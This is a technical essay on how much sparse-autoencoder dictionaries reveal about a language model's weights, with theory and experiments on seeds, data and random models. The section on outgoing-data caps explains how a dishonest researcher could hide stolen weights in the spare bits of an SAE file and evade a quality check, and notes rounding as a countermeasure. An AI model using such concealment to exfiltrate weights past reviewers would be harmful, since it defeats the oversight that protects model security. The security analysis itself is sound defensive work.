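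The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from transformers that had to memorise random strings. An SAE instead learns directions that recur across many activations, so multiplying its parameter count by 3.6 would not show how much it has learned about the weights.

### Caps on outgoing data

Some security proposals cap the total data that may leave a datacenter, because an attacker cannot take more than 10 GB if only 10 GB leaves (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*). The million-feature decoder for Gemma 3 27B would exceed a 10 GB cap at 16 bits per number, and would take up about three quarters of it after lossless compression. Enforcing the cap doesn't require anyone to judge what a file contains, so bits that came from the text or the seed count the same as bits that came from the weights.

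File size matters if the researcher has access to the weights and might be dishonest. A bfloat16 number is essentially the first half of a 32-bit one, and chanind-goodfire's results suggest that an SAE works just as well without the second half. The researcher could overwrite the second half of every number with stolen data, and the dictionary would still pass a quality test. In a 16k SAE for Gemma 3 27B, those halves add up to 0.35 GB, enough for a 4-bit copy of a whole layer. A reviewer can prevent this by rounding the numbers to 16 bits before the file leaves, which also halves how much of the cap the file uses.

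## What theory says activation directions fix and leave free

The size of a dictionary limits how much it can reveal, but not which weights it can reveal. We can work out much of which weights those are from how SAE training works, without an experiment.

### The same distribution from different weights

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, treat an SAE as a model fitted to a distribution p(x), which describes how often each activation vector x occurs at the chosen site. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the loss as an average over that distribution. If two networks have the same p(x) at the site, every SAE has the same loss on both, so the best dictionaries for one network are also the best for the other. Real training uses a finite sample and a random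 seed, but any particular dictionary is still equally likely to come from either network, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Two networks can produce the same distribution of activations and still disagree on every input. Suppose the inputs are two equally common words, one French, written (1, 0), and one German, written (0, 1). One network multiplies its input by [1 0; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows, and the other by [0 1; 1 0]. Both produce (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) half the time, so both yield a dictionary with those two columns. The dictionary doesn't show which column belongs to the French word. The order of the training data doesn't show it either, since researchers usually shuffle the activations. Nelson and colleagues, for example, draw each batch at random from a buffer of 500,000 tokens. A list of example texts for each feature would show which column belongs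 to which word, but the dictionary doesn't contain one.

### Weights that can change without changing the dictionary

The largest group of such weights is everything after the site. The model computes x before it applies any later weight, so no change to those weights can alter p(x). If the next matrix turns (x₁, x₂) into a single number, it could be [1 0], [0 1] or [100 −7], and the dictionary would be the same. For an SAE placed after 17 of the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, the other 45 layers hold about 18.6 billion weights, and the dictionary rules out no value for any of them. (Some models use their embedding matrix a second time as the unembedding matrix. In those models the last matrix is also the first, so it does affect p(x).)

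Training fits early and late layers to each other, so someone who knows how trained models usually turn out could still make guesses about the later layers. But how much the activations vary along a direction can be a very poor guide to how much later layers rely on it. An ordinary SAE used 593 features for one high-variance direction, even though scrambling that direction barely changed the model's output.

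SAEs fine-tuned through the model's output are an exception. Two networks are guaranteed to yield the same dictionaries of this kind only if their later layers also compute the same function, though many different weights can compute it. Transcoders are a partial exception, because their loss depends on which output the MLP produces for each input, but not on anything after the MLP.

Earlier weights do affect p(x), but only through the inputs that actually reach them. Suppose the inputs to a layer always have two equal coordinates, (t, t). The matrices

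W = [1 0; 0 1] and W′ = [6 −5; −2 3]

both return (t, t), although every entry differs. Each row of W′ is a row of W plus a multiple of (1, −1), which is perpendicular to every input the layer receives. In general, if the inputs to a matrix with m rows and n columns have a support of only r dimensions, then m(n − r) of its numbers are free. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list this linear dependence among activations as one of three ways in which a network's weights can vary without any effect on what it does with its training data.

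How much room this leaves in a real model depends on how many dimensions the activations fill. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this with the effective rank. They found the singular values σ_k of a large table of activations (the spread along each of its principal directions), divided each by their total to get shares p_k, and computed

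effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k).

Effective rank can be lower than the number of directions in use. For example, two directions with spreads of 3 and 1 have an effective rank of about 1.75. Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of around 90% of the width for the residual stream and for MLP outputs, and around 60% for attention outputs. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, every singular value of the residual stream was more than 1% of the largest, so its activations varied along every direction. Matrices that read from the residual stream therefore have little or no freedom to change while leaving their outputs exactly the same.

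The weights have more freedom in practice, because SAEs are imprecise. If the activations' spread along a direction is 1% of the largest spread, their variance along it is 0.01% of the largest variance, so changing how a matrix treats that direction barely changes the matrix's output. On activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, the standard SAEs of Nelson and colleagues failed to reconstruct about 17% of the activations' squared length. A change far smaller than that could easily leave no visible trace in the dictionary.

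The neurons inside an MLP give a third kind of freedom, provided the site comes after them. Reordering neurons has no effect there, and neurons can also cancel. Take

W_in = [1 0; 1 0] and W_out = [5 −5; 1 1].

Both neurons compute φ(x₁), and the two columns of W_out sum to (0, 2), so the output is φ(x₁) times (0, 2). Any other pair of columns with that sum would give the same output. If the columns instead summed to zero, as (5, 1) and (−5, −1) do, the neurons' shared incoming weights could be anything without affecting the output.

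Bushnaq and colleagues add a less obvious case, ReLU neurons that fire on exactly the same data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always both positive or both negative, and the MLP's output is v₁ReLU(x₁) + v₂ReLU(x₂). Then v₁ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + (v₂ − v₁)ReLU(x₂) gives the same output on every input that occurs, but not on an input such as (1, −1). They also note that a network's output depends on an attention head's W_V and W_O only through the product W_O W_V. In Qwen3-8B, each of the eight value heads in a layer has size 128, so this leaves 8 × 128² = 131,072 numbers per layer free, less than 0.1% of the layer's weights.

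Some of these freedoms matter more than others to someone who wants to copy the model. Any order of the neurons gives a working copy. A wrong guess outside the support can cause errors only on inputs unlike the text used to collect the activations, while a wrong guess about the later layers ruins the copy immediately.

### When a decoder direction is a weight vector

At some sites, p(x) is so closely tied to one matrix that the dictionary can contain parts of that matrix. The clearest case is the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. If the model adds nothing else at this point, every activation is a row of the embedding matrix. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give a short proof that covers this case. Suppose the vocabulary has V tokens, no two rows are parallel, and a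 dictionary with V columns reconstructs every row exactly, using one column per row. Each row is then a multiple of some column. Two rows can't use the same column, because they would then be parallel. The columns are therefore the rows of the embedding matrix, up to order and scale.

That would reveal the direction of every row in the embedding matrix. It wouldn't reveal the rows' lengths if the columns have length one, or which token each row belongs to, although firing rates might help match common tokens to their columns. Real SAEs usually let several features fire at once, so they can build a row from shared parts, such as one direction for capital letters and another for plurals. The *Gemma Scope 2* and *Qwen-Scope* suites also have no SAEs directly on the embeddings. After the first layer, the residual stream contains the embedding plus that layer's output.

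An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons. If h_j is the strength of neuron j and w_j is its column of W_out, the output is

y = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + b_out.

If a feature fires because of a single neuron, and the other neurons vary independently of it, the best direction for that feature is the neuron's own column, scaled to length one. If two neurons always fire together with strengths in the ratio 2:1, the best single direction is 2w₁ + w₂, also scaled to length one. For columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), this is about (0.89, 0.45), which isn't enough to recover the two columns. At the MLP site in *Gemma Scope 2*, the rescaling step also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, so even a one-neuron feature would point along the column with those factors applied.

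Wang and colleagues note that an attention head of size s passes its result through its own block of W_O, so it can write only to a subspace of the residual stream with at most s dimensions. If an SAE trained on that head's output alone reconstructs it well, the SAE's active columns will lie almost entirely in this subspace, since any component outside it only adds error. The dictionary then reveals the subspace, but not which vectors in it are the block's columns.

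The subspace still determines most of the block. In Qwen3-8B, one head's block has 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 weights. Specifying a 128-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space takes 128 × (4,096 − 128) = 507,904 numbers, 97% as many. The remaining 3% specify the block's columns within the subspace, and changing W_V and W_O together can accommodate any choice of them.

The usual attention SAEs do not isolate one head. The 32 heads in a layer of Qwen3-8B have 32 × 128 = 4,096 dimensions in total, enough to span the whole residual stream, so the span of a dictionary for their summed output need not reveal any single head's subspace. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the attention site comes before W_O, so the dictionary doesn't constrain W_O at all.

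The summed output contains some information about W_O. Wang and colleagues show that the output's variance along any direction is the product of two factors, one from W_O and one from the joined head outputs, and that W_O is mainly responsible for the weakest directions. But someone with only the distribution of the summed output can measure the product, not each factor separately.

Training choices also affect how clearly a dictionary shows the subspace. Dead features keep more or less random directions. In a million-feature attention SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, 87% of the features were dead. Wang and colleagues reduced that share to below 1%, partly by projecting the starting columns onto the directions along which the activations vary most, so that every column contains information about the activations before training begins.

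### When dictionary learning has one answer

Apart from the bias, the MLP's output is W_out h, where h is a vector of neuron strengths. Dictionary learning starts from data of the same form, y = Aa, where both the matrix A and the codes a are unknown. If the neurons are sparse enough and the problem has a unique answer, a perfect SAE trained on the MLP's output would have the columns of W_out as its dictionary.

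Hillar and Sommer worked out when activations determine a unique dictionary A. They assume that every code has at most k active features and that A meets the spark condition, meaning that no two different such codes give the same activation. Shi and colleagues give a simple example of different codes giving the same activation. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane sum to zero, so an activation with all three features equally active looks the same as one with none.

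Under these assumptions, and with enough samples from every combination of k features, any other dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data with at most k active features has the same columns, up to order and scale. For ReLU neurons, order and positive scale are exactly the properties that can change without affecting the network's output, so the dictionary would capture everything important about W_out.

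If the strengths are random, "enough samples" in Hillar and Sommer's result means k + 1 samples from every combination of active features. An SAE with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, the size that Nelson and colleagues use, has about 3 × 10⁹⁶ combinations. No collection of text comes close to providing that many samples, but this number is sufficient, not necessary, and far less data may be enough.

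*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxes several of these conditions. Its theorem allows noise, and the error in the recovered columns grows only in proportion to that noise. As few combinations as there are features can be enough, provided each combination has many samples and, for every feature, the combinations that contain it have no other feature in common.

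The theorem also covers dictionaries that are too large, though its guarantee weakens quickly. If the data have m true features, each in r of the combinations, and the dictionary has e surplus columns, the dictionary must contain at least m − (r − 1)e of the true directions. With 4,096 true features and r = 40, a surplus of 100 columns reduces the guarantee to 196 directions, and a surplus of 106 removes it. The trainer has to pick the dictionary size M without knowing the true number of features in the language model, if there is one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a theorem for identifying the smallest set of features that explains the data when their number is unknown, but it too requires a limit on how many features each data point contains.

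*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that calculating exactly whether a dictionary meets the spark condition is NP-hard, so practitioners use simpler tests. A common one looks at the largest overlap (cosine) between any two columns. An overlap below 1/(2k − 1), or about 0.013 for k = 40, guarantees the condition. But by the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues discuss, some pair among 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions must overlap by at least 0.033. A dictionary of that size therefore always fails the test for k = 40, whether or not its answer is unique.

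Nelson and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering only the combinations that occur in the data. They prove that two SAEs trained on the same distribution have nearly the same columns and codes, up to order and sign, if four conditions hold:

- Both SAEs have low reconstruction error on essentially every activation.
- The columns that fire on any two activations, taken together, are close to perpendicular.
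- The combinations are varied enough that, among other things, no two features always fire together.
- The strengths within each combination vary freely.

The remaining differences between the two SAEs go to zero as the reconstruction error does. Under the theorem, D is therefore a property of p(x) rather than a result of the random seed. Connecting p(x) to the weights takes a further argument, such as the one about W_out.

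Training can also fail to find the dictionary even when it is unique. On artificial data with 4,096 known directions and exactly sparse codes, the matched columns of two standard SAEs had an average cosine of 0.61. A version with a more powerful encoder and two other changes reached 0.999. On Pythia-160M, however, that version scored 0.80 and the standard SAE 0.81, so success on artificial data doesn't guarantee success on a real model.

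Several negative results concern the codes but not the directions. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while different features fire. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions, where the second and third point in opposite directions. The true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right directions reconstructs this activation perfectly but returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These wrong strengths would mislead someone interpreting the activation, but they matter less to someone looking for weights, who needs only the directions.

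Tang and colleagues found that an SAE with more columns than true features can reach zero loss without getting any of the directions right. Suppose that each activation is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and that the dictionary has columns along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first two columns add up to a multiple of (1, 0), and the first and third to a multiple of (0, 1), so reconstruction is perfect even though no column points along a true direction. A limit of one active feature would rule out this dictionary, but in practice the trainer sets the limit without knowing how many features are really active.

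### Features that occur together

Language systematically violates the condition on combinations because some features occur only with others. Suppose a model has one feature for text in Romance languages and another for French. Every combination that contains the French feature also contains the Romance one, because French is a Romance language. This violates both the overlap condition of Garfinkle and Hillar and the variety condition of Nelson and colleagues.

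Let d_R and d_F be the Romance and French directions, and suppose French text activates both with strength 1, giving d_R + d_F. An SAE could learn the two true directions and use two active features, or replace d_F with a single column along d_R + d_F and use one. A penalty on active features favors the second option, so the SAE learns the mixed column, and the Romance feature does not activate on French text. Researchers call this feature absorption, and Tang and colleagues show that hierarchies of concepts naturally produce it. If d_R and d_F were the columns of two neurons in W_out, the dictionary would contain their sum in place of d_F.

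Levine says that network activations "flout" the classical hypotheses because their features co-occur, and poses the general case as an open problem. A solution would determine when the best dictionary has the true directions and when it merges some of them, given the overlaps between directions, the sparsity, the number of samples and the correlations between features. Until someone solves it, the uniqueness theorems don't justify reading the columns of a language-model dictionary as columns of W_out, though they don't show that this reading is always wrong. A feature that fires in many different contexts, and not regularly with any other feature, may well satisfy the conditions locally even if the dictionary as a whole does not.

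### Features of the activations and features of the model

In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued more broadly against studying activations one layer at a time. They distinguished features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of p(x), from features of the model, which the network uses in its computations. An SAE is trained to find features of the activations, and they argued that it may well miss features of the model. They were writing about interpretability rather than recovering weights, but several of their examples apply to both.

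One example is a network that computes a function of two inputs, x and y. In the data, every pair (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two inputs as unrelated. An SAE would still divide the curve into short segments, with a feature for each. Those features describe the world that produced the data, so a reader who took them as evidence about the weights would be looking for a mechanism that the network doesn't have.

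Another example has blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, with later layers that read colour and shape separately. A dictionary of colours and shapes needs two active features per object, whereas a dictionary with one feature for each kind of object needs only one. Sparsity therefore favours the four combined features, even though the network uses the separate ones. The Apollo researchers acknowledged that this doesn't always happen. With three features active in each of two groups, separate features need 3 + 3 = 6 active at a time and combined ones need 3 × 3 = 9, so sparsity would favour the separate features. They argued that sparsity determines which features an SAE learns in both cases, and the sparser description need not be the one that later layers use.

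The example most relevant to weights is a small MLP that approximates x² with ten ReLU neurons. The output matrix W_out reads a single direction in the ten-dimensional space of neurons, the one that gives a good approximation of x². The other nine perpendicular directions are by-products. An SAE trained on the neurons would return several directions but would probably miss the important one, because nothing in the neurons' distribution distinguishes it. Since that direction is W_out, this is a case where the dictionary does not determine a later weight matrix. One commenter found that the direction can be recovered from gradients, because the gradient of the output with respect to the neurons is always a multiple of W_out. However, computing gradients requires access to the layers after the site.

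Other commenters thought the argument proved less than it seemed to. One replied that an SAE may find the right features at a different level of detail. Features for red squares and red circles together cover everything red, so a researcher can look at both to see what the model does with red things. Studying the same computation at several levels might be an advantage. The Apollo researchers answered that the same defence works for the model's raw neurons, since every feature of the model is a combination of neuron directions and the neurons have no reconstruction error. They said that finding the right combination is the whole task, and that it requires information about later layers. The commenter replied that SAE features are still easier for people to understand than neurons, and that knowing which concepts a model represents would be a great achievement even without knowing the exact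 structure it uses.

Another suggestion was to test each feature by changing it and seeing how the output changes. If the model ignores the curve in the data, changing the curve features in ways that affect only the curve should have no special effect. This would separate many features of the data from features of the model. One objection was that a direction close to the right one would have nearly the same effect, so the test can show that a feature affects the output but not that its direction is exact. The test also requires running the model, which someone with only the exported dictionary can't do.

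Tools that use several layers, such as transcoders, can still split a curve into separate features. Another commenter pointed out that if an MLP simply rotates the two-dimensional space containing the curve, a transcoder would still learn a feature for each segment and map it to the rotated segment. The Apollo researchers agreed, and said that transcoders and similar tools are a step in the right direction but share some of the same problems.

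The commenters made a reasonable case that SAEs are useful for interpretation, and the Apollo researchers accepted that their own argument was not conclusive. But the level-of-detail defence helps very little with weight recovery. Once the dictionary columns span the space, every direction is some combination of them, and picking out the right one requires the later weights that the dictionary was supposed to reveal. The Apollo researchers proposed decomposing the weights themselves instead. The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) does this by looking for parts of the weights that can be removed on some inputs without changing the result, which requires already having the weights.

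## Experiments that change the model, the seed or the data

What an SAE learns depends on the model's weights, the text run through the model, and the SAE's own training, including its random seed. Researchers have changed each of these while keeping the others fixed. Most wanted to know whether SAEs are trustworthy for interpretation, but their results also help show which parts of a dictionary could be evidence about the weights.

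### Random weights in place of trained ones

The most drastic change is to replace the trained weights with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (Their paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

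- The ordinary trained model.
- A model with every weight matrix redrawn at random, using the mean and variance of the trained matrix.
- The same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices left in place.
- The model as it was before its first training step.
- A control with trained weights, in which fresh noise replaces a token's embedding each time the token occurs.

The text stayed the same, and so did the SAE settings: an expansion factor of 64, with 32 active features per token.

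The main measure was an automated interpretability score. A language model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes an explanation, such as "words about size". A language model then receives passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the feature fires on those tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, which fits earlier work that found a clear gap in one-layer transformers.

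The features of the randomised and trained models differed more than their scores did. In the randomised models, most features fired on one token or a handful. One feature from an untrained model fired on the word "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches or running shoes. An explanation for such a feature is easy to write and check, so it scores well. In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens. It was only in the trained models that Heap and colleagues found features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

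Dictionaries can get similar scores without containing similar directions. If the activations are x = Dz plus a little noise, where z is a sparse list of strengths, and the network multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is (WD)z plus noise. The strengths z stay the same, but each column d_i becomes Wd_i. Heap and colleagues use this to show that even a random matrix preserves sparse structure. If W is a random rotation of a 4,096-dimensional space, the width of the largest Pythia model, the best SAE fires on the same tokens as before and gets the same interpretability score, but a typical column has a cosine of about 0.016 with the column it replaces.

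The experiment therefore tests the score more than the dictionary's content, but it does show that some features are weak evidence about training. Even a random network preserves information about its input token, so a feature for the word "trainers" can appear whether or not the model has learned anything, though the feature's direction still depends on the weights.

### Different seeds, same model and text

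If two SAEs train on the same model and the same text, any difference between their dictionaries comes from SAE training. The order of the features is arbitrary, so they must be matched before the dictionaries can be compared. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

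SAEs trained from different seeds on the output of an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42%, even though they had seen the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. With seven more seeds, about 35% of the features in one Pythia dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

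The threshold of 0.7 is far above what chance would produce, since the closest of 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.07 with a given column. But it is a loose standard for reading weights from the columns, because when two unit-length columns have a cosine of 0.7, only 49% of one column's squared length lies along the other.

A feature without a match can still be meaningful. One Pythia feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865, but its alignment with its partner in the second SAE was only 0.10. The activations apparently contain more patterns than one dictionary can hold, and the seed affects which ones it learns. Usually, features that fired often were shared and rare ones were not.

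Paulo and Belrose also found less sharing between seeds with larger dictionaries and with more active features per token, and more sharing with longer training. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports an extreme case of the effect of longer training, in a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. A researcher who stops training once the reconstruction error levels off may therefore export columns that are still changing.

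A shared seed can also make dictionaries look more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the first *Gemma Scope* suite started from the same seed. They suspect this explains some of the matches other researchers found between adjacent layers.

### The effect of massive activations

Massive activations are one source of disagreement between seeds. They are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied them in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, using the middle layers of ten language models, where 70% to 99.9% of the activations' variance lay along a single direction. Their TopK SAEs kept the 64 strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero.

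A TopK SAE can reconstruct the same direction from many different sets of columns. Suppose the activation is (12, 0, 0) and one dictionary has the columns (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0). With a strength of 10 each, their second coordinates cancel and they sum to exactly (12, 0, 0). Another seed might produce (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which work equally well. But each column of the first dictionary has a cosine of only 0.36 with each column of the second, so none counts as shared.

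These features also look extremely important, because setting one to zero can badly disrupt the model. Setting the first one to zero, for example, leaves (6, −8, 0), which is wrong in two coordinates. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the next-token loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

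Their correction removes the dominant direction from the activations before SAE training and adds it back to the reconstruction. The table gives the percentage of features shared between seeds, counting a feature as shared if its column has a cosine of at least 0.7 with any column in the other dictionary.

| Model | Top 50, ordinary | Top 50, corrected | All live features, ordinary | All live features, corrected |
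|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 46.6 | 44.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0 | 95.5 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 94.5 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 99.5 | 47.8 | 61.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 93.5 | 58.1 | 62.1 |

Across the affected models, the correction raised sharing among the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Massive activations therefore explain most of the disagreement about the most important features. They explain much less of the disagreement across whole dictionaries, where sharing stayed between 44% and 68%. Even in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the correction raised whole-dictionary sharing the most, it removed only about a quarter of the disagreement.

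The percentages for whole dictionaries also leave out features that rarely fire. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 9,795 of the ordinary SAE's 16,384 features fired often enough to count as live. Of these, 66% were shared, which is about 6,500 features, or 40% of the columns a researcher would export. This dictionary is much smaller than Paulo and Belrose's and describes a different site, so the two sharing rates are not directly comparable.

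Another remedy is to change the loss function so that it penalises total strength. In the example above, this penalty favours the single column along (1, 0, 0), which needs a total strength of 12, over the two tilted columns, which need 20. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty on GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and sharing across the dictionary rose from 45.8% to 57.3%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

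A much stronger penalty on Pythia-1.4B raised sharing across the dictionary to 92.8%, but left only about eight features active per token. The SAE also failed to reconstruct 54% of the variance outside the dominant direction, compared with 23% without the penalty. Two SAEs can therefore share features because their loss function pushes them towards the same simplification, so a high level of sharing doesn't guarantee a detailed description of the activations.

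### Columns that vary within a stable subspace

In the three-coordinate example, the two dictionaries have no column in common, but the columns of each add up to a multiple of (1, 0, 0). A group of columns can therefore determine a direction even when none of them points along it. Many features that fail to recur may likewise belong to groups that determine the same direction in each dictionary.

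In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the residual stream of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a column whose cosine similarity with that feature's column was at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were close to that average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

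The unstable features were mostly for word fragments, punctuation and capital letters. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to offset their lower firing rate.

The unstable columns differed individually from seed to seed, but together they occupied much the same part of the space. Their effective rank was 59% to 65% of the model's width, compared with about 80% for the stable columns. The main directions among one seed's unstable columns also described another seed's unstable columns well. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that training with different seeds often produces different axes within the same subspace.

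However, large subspaces overlap a great deal by chance. Delisle and Tan allowed for this when they compared groups of columns that lean towards the dominant direction. For directions in one seed's subspace, they measured the average share of squared length that also lies in the other seed's subspace. In GPT-2 this was 0.68, when chance would give 0.59. In Pythia-6.9B, where the subspaces were much smaller relative to the model's width, it was 0.27, when chance would give 0.03. The subspaces overlap more than chance would predict in both models, but they are far from identical.

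For recovering weights, a stable subspace is weaker evidence than a stable column, because it leaves the individual vectors open.

Several dictionaries for the same site can reveal more than a single dictionary does. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the ones most likely to recur. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. Anyone who receives several dictionaries can sort the features the same way and set aside many of the columns that depend on the seed. A reviewer should therefore not assume that releasing a dictionary from a second seed only adds noise.

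### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. They used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with an expansion factor of 32 and 500 million tokens of web text. Besides ordinary SAEs, they trained three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** The columns of D stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns to use them.
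- **Soft-frozen decoder:** Each column can move, but its cosine with its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features per token and starting directions drawn uniformly at random. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation. The probing test uses a single feature to recognise a concept such as a person's profession, and chance is 0.5. The editing test swaps feature values between tokens, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

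| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fully trained SAE did no better than the soft-frozen one at editing and only slightly better on automated interpretability (0.90 versus 0.88). Across all the layers and designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested for significance, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, but did significantly better on probing in only 21 of 30 and on editing in only 20 of 30. Each comparison used three seeds, so the tests could easily have missed modest differences. The abstract's claim that the restricted SAEs match trained ones is fair for some of the scores but not for reconstruction.

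The frozen decoder is the most useful case for judging what a release reveals, because the columns of D are drawn before the SAE is trained on any activations. Someone who received only D would learn the model's width and nothing else about its weights, even though the SAE scored 0.669 on probing. Everything this SAE has learned about the activations is in its encoder, thresholds and biases. Good test scores for an SAE therefore don't prove that its decoder contains information about the model.

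The soft-frozen decoder does contain learned information, although its columns also look nearly random. A column that has moved as far as allowed is 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction that training can choose freely. In Gemma-2-2B, the perpendicular direction has 2,303 coordinates, almost as many as the column itself. Someone who knows the seed can regenerate the starting direction and subtract it, leaving only what the SAE learned. The learned part matters because allowing the columns to move this far raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.785.

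A column of the soft-frozen decoder cannot point in an arbitrary direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given direction is within reach of any of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The same calculation applies to a weight-matrix column unrelated to those starting points. A dictionary can therefore do well on the editing test even when there is practically no chance that it contains that column.

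Ordinary SAEs may spend much of their training in a similar state. In one unrestricted run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most columns had barely turned from their starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that SAEs get most of their accuracy from small adjustments to random columns.

They also tested SAEs on artificial activations with known directions. The data had 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time, and each SAE had the correct dictionary size and target sparsity. When every direction was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the data were enough to identify the directions. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of them found only 3. With more realistic frequencies, the TopK SAE found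 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common directions. TopK had no such advantage on real activations, so its success here may be specific to the artificial data.

### Different text, same model

Changing the text an SAE is trained on, while keeping the model's weights fixed, can alter its dictionary more than changing the seed. Seonglae Cho's February 2025 post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compared the two using SAEs for GPT-2. Dictionaries with 12,288 features shared about 55% of them when only the seed differed, and between 6% and 29% when only the text differed. The overlap was lowest between dictionaries trained on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories, and on web text from RedPajama. It was highest between those trained on RedPajama and on the Pile, another large collection. Changing the SAE's design or the number of active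 features left between 33% and 60% shared. Cho used only one pair of seeds, so the exact percentages could shift, but the gap between the effects of text and seed is large.

Some comparisons change more than the text. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares two dictionaries for Pythia-70M, one trained on RedPajama and one on the Pile. The Pile dictionary was trained on 82 times as many tokens, in longer passages, and used half as many active features. Any of these differences could have changed the features.

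Refusals show what a dictionary can miss. Earlier research had found a direction in chat models that controls whether they refuse a request. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on the Pile for the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat couldn't rebuild this direction from a few interpretable features. The post remedied this by training a new SAE on chat data, without changing the model. The weights already supported refusals, but web text contains few requests for a chat model to refuse.

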